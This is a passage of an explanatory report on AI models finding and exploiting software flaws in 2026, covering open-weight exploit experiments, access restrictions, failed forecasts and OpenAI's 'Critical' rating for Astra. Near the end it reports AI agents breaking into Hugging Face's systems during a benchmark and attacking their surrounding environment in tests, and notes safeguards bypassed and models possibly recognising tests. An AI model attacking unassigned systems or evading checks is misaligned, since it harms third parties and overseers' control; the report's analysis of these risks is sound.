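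Attribution is uncertain too. The headline *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the operators as Russian-speaking, and the configuration file did contain comments in Russian. One comment, an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat", sounds like a chatbot addressing its user, so a model may have written the file in whatever language the operator was using. The comments fit a Russian-speaking operator, but they don't identify a group or a government, and someone could have used Russian to mislead investigators.

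Overall statistics avoid the problem of judging single cases, but they can't show which exploits AI wrote. Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Markovic reports that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and that there were 22 zero-day exploits in August, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The rise fits what models could do by then, but a single month's count can be high by chance, and better detection would also raise it.

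### Firefox exploits from published fixes

Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model alone. Its experiment concerned the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's fixes are often visible in its code before the release that contains them, and anyone can read a fix and work out what was wrong.

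In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the task to GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. They tested it on six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, giving it up to 48 hours per version and only the information available when that version came out.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. For each, it built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

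The published fixes weren't enough by themselves. In one attempt, the model used a fix for a memory bug to work out how to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. It had to add several more stages, diagnosing crashes and abandoning failed approaches. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a zero-day, a second flaw that nobody had published.

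Several attacks shared that second flaw, so the six successes aren't all independent. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make future attacks of this kind harder.

The $1,000 figure also excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000 in model fees, or more than $16,000 per version, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would have to do some of that preparation too, but could reuse it for later releases. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, a description that fits the information they gave the model better than it fits their budget.

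GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, even though the researchers also spent about $100,000 on that attempt. They caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer planned to release its weights in early November. The results suggest that in the autumn of 2026 an open-weight model could attack one major browser cheaply but not the other.

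### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI also compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index that combines several cyber benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap has narrowed since 2025. Its estimate of four to seven months covers the older GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Because the two groups used different tests and models, Epoch AI's slightly higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

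Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in the ability to write exploits. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6, which could rarely write an exploit without help. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind, they would match OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel in April or May 2027. This estimate is rough because the lag on a broad index may differ from the lag on this task.

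Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did very poorly on ExploitGym. For the later GLM-5.3, Z.ai deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Relative to those two models, it was therefore better at triggering known flaws than at exploiting them.

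*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains how Z.ai dealt with the shortage of training tasks and verifiers. AI agents built the practice environments and, for some tasks, the reward signals. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable, then scored the model's attempts. Z.ai counted the grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. The company also studied reward hacking and tried to prevent it.

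This is some of the clearest evidence that security training contributes to a leading open-weight model. But the model's general coding ability improved at the same time, and Z.ai's results don't separate the effects of the two.

### What retraining adds

Comparisons of this kind test open-weight models as their developers released them, but anyone with the weights can remove a model's safety controls and fine-tune it for particular tasks (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Users can also run the model on their own computers, where no company can see their requests or close their accounts.

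The cost of reinforcement learning depends on the size of the model and the difficulty of the task. Training a small specialist model like PrivEsc-LLM can cost little more than $100, which a small criminal group could easily afford. Xiaomi spent millions on reinforcement learning for its far larger general model. Training on that scale would suit a government or a very successful criminal organization, which would also need people able to build the training environments.

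Retraining doesn't necessarily close a large gap. For example, OpenAI's retrained version of gpt-oss still fell short of o3. But GLM-5.3 is a much stronger starting point. It can already complete some browser attacks, so reinforcement learning would have successes to reinforce. The lag that Epoch AI and AISI measured is therefore better read as the gap for an attacker who uses a downloaded model unchanged.

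### What restricted access can prevent

AI companies have tried to give defenders strong models before attackers can get them. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners first and delayed releasing its weights because of the cyber risk. These arrangements differ from an open release mainly in that the developer keeps more control.

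| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted programme | Approved organizations | Choose users, watch for misuse and withdraw access |
| Public service | Any customer | Block requests and close accounts |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Nothing about copies that people have downloaded |

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic expected other developers to catch up with Mythos Preview and restricted access to it to give defenders a head start. Participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that time. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say it too can build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques usually get past its safeguards.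 Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiment supports both points, since GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits and no provider's safeguards interrupted it.

A restricted programme can keep a particular model away from most attackers for as long as its developer protects the weights. It may also slow imitators, because a competitor can train on another model's answers only if it can obtain them. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Graphistry have suggested that GLM-5.2 was trained partly on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment, and the suggestion remains unproven.

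Restricting access to a model can't stop another company from developing the same ability independently. Once that company publishes its model's weights, attackers can use that model instead, so restrictions on the original do little to hold them back. The restrictions still keep attackers from using the strongest models, which matters for targets such as Chrome that attackers can't yet break with open-weight models. But they also keep the strongest models from defenders outside the access programme, including many small software projects, who may then have to rely on the same open-weight models as the attackers.

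### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to get fixes onto people's machines. Thousands of reported flaws are still waiting for patches, so a lead of four to seven months can run out before they are fixed. The programmes can also help attackers in the short term, since each fix may reveal a flaw before users have installed the patch.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and once users install the fix for a flaw, every attack that depends on it stops working. Mozilla's patch in Firefox 159 removed a part that several of GLM-5.3's attacks shared. But an attacker needs only one chain of flaws that works on one target, and many organizations take weeks or months to install updates.

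Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to. Ament and colleagues cite an Anthropic demonstration in which Mythos used only the compiled programs to work out what Windows patches had fixed. They haven't tested whether open-weight models can do the same, and they make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more overall.

They recommend shortening the patch gap. Developers could keep security fixes private until a release is ready, move fixes from test versions to the public version sooner, and avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week. But GLM-5.3 needed less than two days for each exploit, so a fix published at the start of a weekly cycle could leave users exposed for five days or more.

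## Predictions that autonomous zero-day discovery was distant

Few official assessments predicted that AI would find and exploit zero-days without expert help by 2026. Most gave no date and described only what models couldn't yet do, which readers can easily mistake for a forecast. The clearest dated predictions came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

### Official assessments from 2024 to early 2026

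In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that over the next two years AI would make exploit development and vulnerability research more efficient, but that both would "continue to rely on human expertise". The agency therefore expected any benefit to go mostly to attackers who were already capable. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and warned that one could have significant implications for zero-day exploits. The forecast held up for most of those two years.

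NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. The agency now thought that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" (a 25–35% chance on the probability scale British intelligence analysts use) and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. It also wrote that technical surprise was likely.

Whether that forecast has failed depends on what "advanced" means. The exploit_agent system that Google found in November 2026 wrote and launched exploits without a person involved, but it worked from published fixes for web applications. Nobody has publicly documented a real attack in which an AI system found a zero-day in well-defended software and carried out the whole intrusion alone. The agency's prediction about who would benefit was less accurate. It expected AI to improve zero-day discovery for skilled groups that could fine-tune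 models or build their own, but Epoch AI's researchers found and exploited a Firefox zero-day using only a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a review by international experts, said that AI systems had found zero-days, but not very complicated ones, and that traditional methods of searching source code still dominated. Models working without guidance couldn't solve capture-the-flag challenges that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes. At the time, OpenAI rated its o1 model as low-risk for cybersecurity. The company first treated a model as "High" in February 2026 and raised its rating to "Critical", the top level, that September.

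Later assessments were similar. In November 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs* reported that AI could compete with elite human teams in hacking contests but still needed human guidance to chain exploits into a complete campaign. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but "cannot yet execute them autonomously". By then, one AI developer had reported that attackers used its models for 80–90% of the work in an intrusion.

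That was a fair description of the public evidence in February, but it was soon outdated. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of zero-days and produced working exploits. The February report also said that AI lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption, but by July Mythos Preview had found the mathematical weakness in HAWK.

Large expert reviews take months to write, which explains part of the error. The January 2025 report included a note on advances made after it was finished. The sudden jump in exploit skill between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was also hard to foresee.

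### Researchers who expected it sooner

Some researchers had claimed early success. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) described teams of agents that could exploit flaws without being given a description of them, which is what "zero-day" meant in the title. Single agents did poorly at this task. The January 2025 safety report called the flaws relatively simple. Schneier's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025) gave examples of AI hacking that was already happening. Criminals had used Claude to decide which data to steal and how much ransom to demand, and others had built agents to break into networks and stay there. These examples supported his argument about automation more than any claim about unknown flaws.

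After finding a Linux zero-day with o3 in 2025, Sean Heelan told expert vulnerability researchers that "the machines aren't about to replace you". By January 2026 he had changed his mind, and in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* he advised people to prepare for a near future in which computing budgets, not the number of skilled hackers, would limit how many exploits a state or criminal group could produce.

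He based this on an experiment with QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter in which his own AI agent had found a zero-day. He asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit the flaw in six scenarios, with different goals and defences. They wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most challenges took less than an hour, and a run that used its full allowance cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

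Heelan argued that a task can be industrialized when an agent can search for solutions by itself and a fast, accurate verifier can check them without a person. Exploit development meets both conditions. He cautioned that his evidence was limited because his target, QuickJS, has less than a tenth of the code of the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox. Someone would have to pay for further tests to find out whether the result holds for harder targets.

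He therefore asked AI companies to run their agents against the Linux kernel and Firefox and publish how much computing they used and how many exploits they got, even if they got none. Less than ten months later, OpenAI reported 948 kernel exploits and the cost of the run, which showed that his forecast was right, at least for exploit development.

### What became of the reasons for expecting a long wait

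Rare success was a serious obstacle to training with pass-or-fail rewards. The January 2025 report made the related point that hacking involves many subtasks with no feedback along the way. This objection is weaker now that benchmarks such as ExploitBench score the intermediate steps automatically and stronger models succeed often enough to learn from whole exploits. The problem remains for the hardest targets, where even leading models fail every time.

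The size of real programs no longer prevents models from finding flaws in them. When Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing a known flaw, the model found it in 8 of 100 runs, but with about 12,000 lines it succeeded in only one. He concluded that o3 was useful for problems that fit in under 10,000 lines. Later systems avoided this limit by dividing the work, as OpenAI's scout agents did with the Linux kernel. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* had already reported that one system in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code.

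Researchers also doubted that success with source code would carry over to programs available only as compiled code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra fully solved 99.2% of the challenges in SRE-Bench within four tries, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark requires a model to work out what compiled programs do. The programs were privately developed, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized them. This result mostly removes the doubt about understanding compiled code, though some attacks that depend on that understanding will still fail.

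The February 2026 report attributed the absence of autonomous attacks mainly to agents' difficulty with long chains of steps. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from simple errors. They have improved considerably since then. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra completed 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, though its average success rate was 59%.

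Exploits also seemed to require more precision than a language model could manage. The January 2025 report noted that one wrong character can ruin an attack. Such errors matter much less when an agent has a copy of the target to test, because it can run its code, look at what went wrong in a debugger and try again. Heelan's agents worked out how to read and change QuickJS's memory in this way, with no public exploit to copy. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* likewise attributes the models' success to repeated small improvements, and contrasts that success with their unreliable bug reports in 2025.

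Mitigations still stop many exploits, as ExploitGym showed, but they are a weaker defence than they were. In Heelan's hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 got past several modern protections at once in just over three hours. This cost about $50, or closer to $150 counting all four agents he ran in parallel. The agents used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, and didn't find a new, general way to defeat any of them. OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel, however, produced some techniques that were new to outside experts.

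Assessors who thought autonomous zero-day discovery was distant most often cited the need for expert judgement. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) listed deep expertise as a bottleneck for finding zero-days. Some tests no longer require this expertise, because OpenAI barred its experts from giving Astra any ideas. But maintainers still have to judge which reported bugs are real vulnerabilities, and how to rank and repair them.

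Heelan also pointed out that an exploit writer can fail thousands of times on a private copy of a program, while an intruder in a live network may get only one chance, because a single mistake can alert the defenders. Later work has barely reduced this difficulty. He thought his experiment was less informative about such tasks, and Irregular's evasion tests support his caution. Astra averaged 52% on them and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

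### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. The level comes from its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding which precautions a model needs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received.

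A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and without human intervention.
- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from beginning to end, when given only a general goal.

The most important evidence came from two tests supervised by OpenAI's experts. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and could use up to 64 subagents. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest where to look.

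In the first test, Astra took 29 hours to combine several unknown flaws in a widely used browser into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The experts then discovered that the version they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the second test, Astra gained root access on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

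Several benchmarks provided supporting evidence. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, as reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the last row is from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (known V8 flaws) | 78.5% | 100% |
| OpenAI's version with V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
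| Sandbox Bench (software like OpenAI's internal systems) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (current real software and hardware) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative result. OpenAI says memorization may have inflated it, and describes a case in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and exploited a different old one. Its score on the newer flaws was much lower, although they may also be harder. While working on them, Astra found and exploited two zero-days that weren't part of the test. The ExploitGym scores come from a revised benchmark with no time limit, so they aren't comparable with the two-hour results for Mythos Preview.

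Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber are more relevant to the rating. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days. FrontierCyber gives the model a security goal without a planted flaw or prepared route. Astra solved 63% of FrontierCyber's easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in several targets, including a widely used database and a mobile device.

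However, neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the browser attack that Irregular describes, the sandbox was switched off. OpenAI's experts did see Astra break into hardened software, but the targets may have been different, and OpenAI gave Astra a great deal of time and computing. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has described only two such tests in detail. There is strong evidence of a large increase in ability, but weaker evidence that Astra fully met the first condition.

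The rating changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra. In August the company paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, encrypted saved copies of the model and began monitoring all of its activity as an agent. It also delayed parts of the release for several weeks. OpenAI still released the model, announcing on 3 September in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it was available.

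OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, not to ordinary customers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the public version to refuse more harmful requests. In a test with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate system monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that this system may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

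### What "autonomous" can mean

People can disagree about whether AI finds zero-days autonomously because they mean different things by "autonomously". The definition of "Critical" rules out human intervention while the model works, but people may still have prepared the tools, chosen the target or checked the result.

| Meaning | Met by December 2026? | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody guides the model after the first prompt | Yes, in tests | Astra's attack on a hardened operating system |
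| Nobody builds a special pipeline for the search | Yes, in tests | Astra working in OpenAI's standard coding tool |
| Nobody validates the results | Partly | Exploits that a program tests automatically |
| Nobody chooses the target | Not shown for zero-days | The break-in at Hugging Face |

Astra's operating-system test is a clear case of work without guidance. The browser test is slightly less clear because the experts had to ask for a second version, though they gave no advice on how to make it. Neither test used a pipeline built specifically for finding vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI's larger Linux search depended on one. For Astra's tests, people had built the general coding tool and installed the debuggers, much as an employer would for a human researcher.

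Exploits are easier to validate automatically than bug reports. Reports without exploits are less reliable, as curl's maintainer found. But an automatic check of an exploit still depends on a realistic target. The experts noticed that Astra's first browser attack had succeeded against a version with missing protections.

In nearly all the published searches, people chose the software to attack, and the agents decided only which parts of it to examine. In the known exception, which was an accident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a run of ExploitGym. They had been told to write exploits for the benchmark. Fortune (2026) reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not Astra.

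The incident shows that agents can pick a real target that nobody assigned to them. OpenAI doesn't specify in *Path to Astra* what kind of flaw they used, so the incident doesn't establish that agents can also break into such a target with a zero-day. OpenAI later simulated the situation by giving agents very hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't make the model reliable elsewhere, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested.
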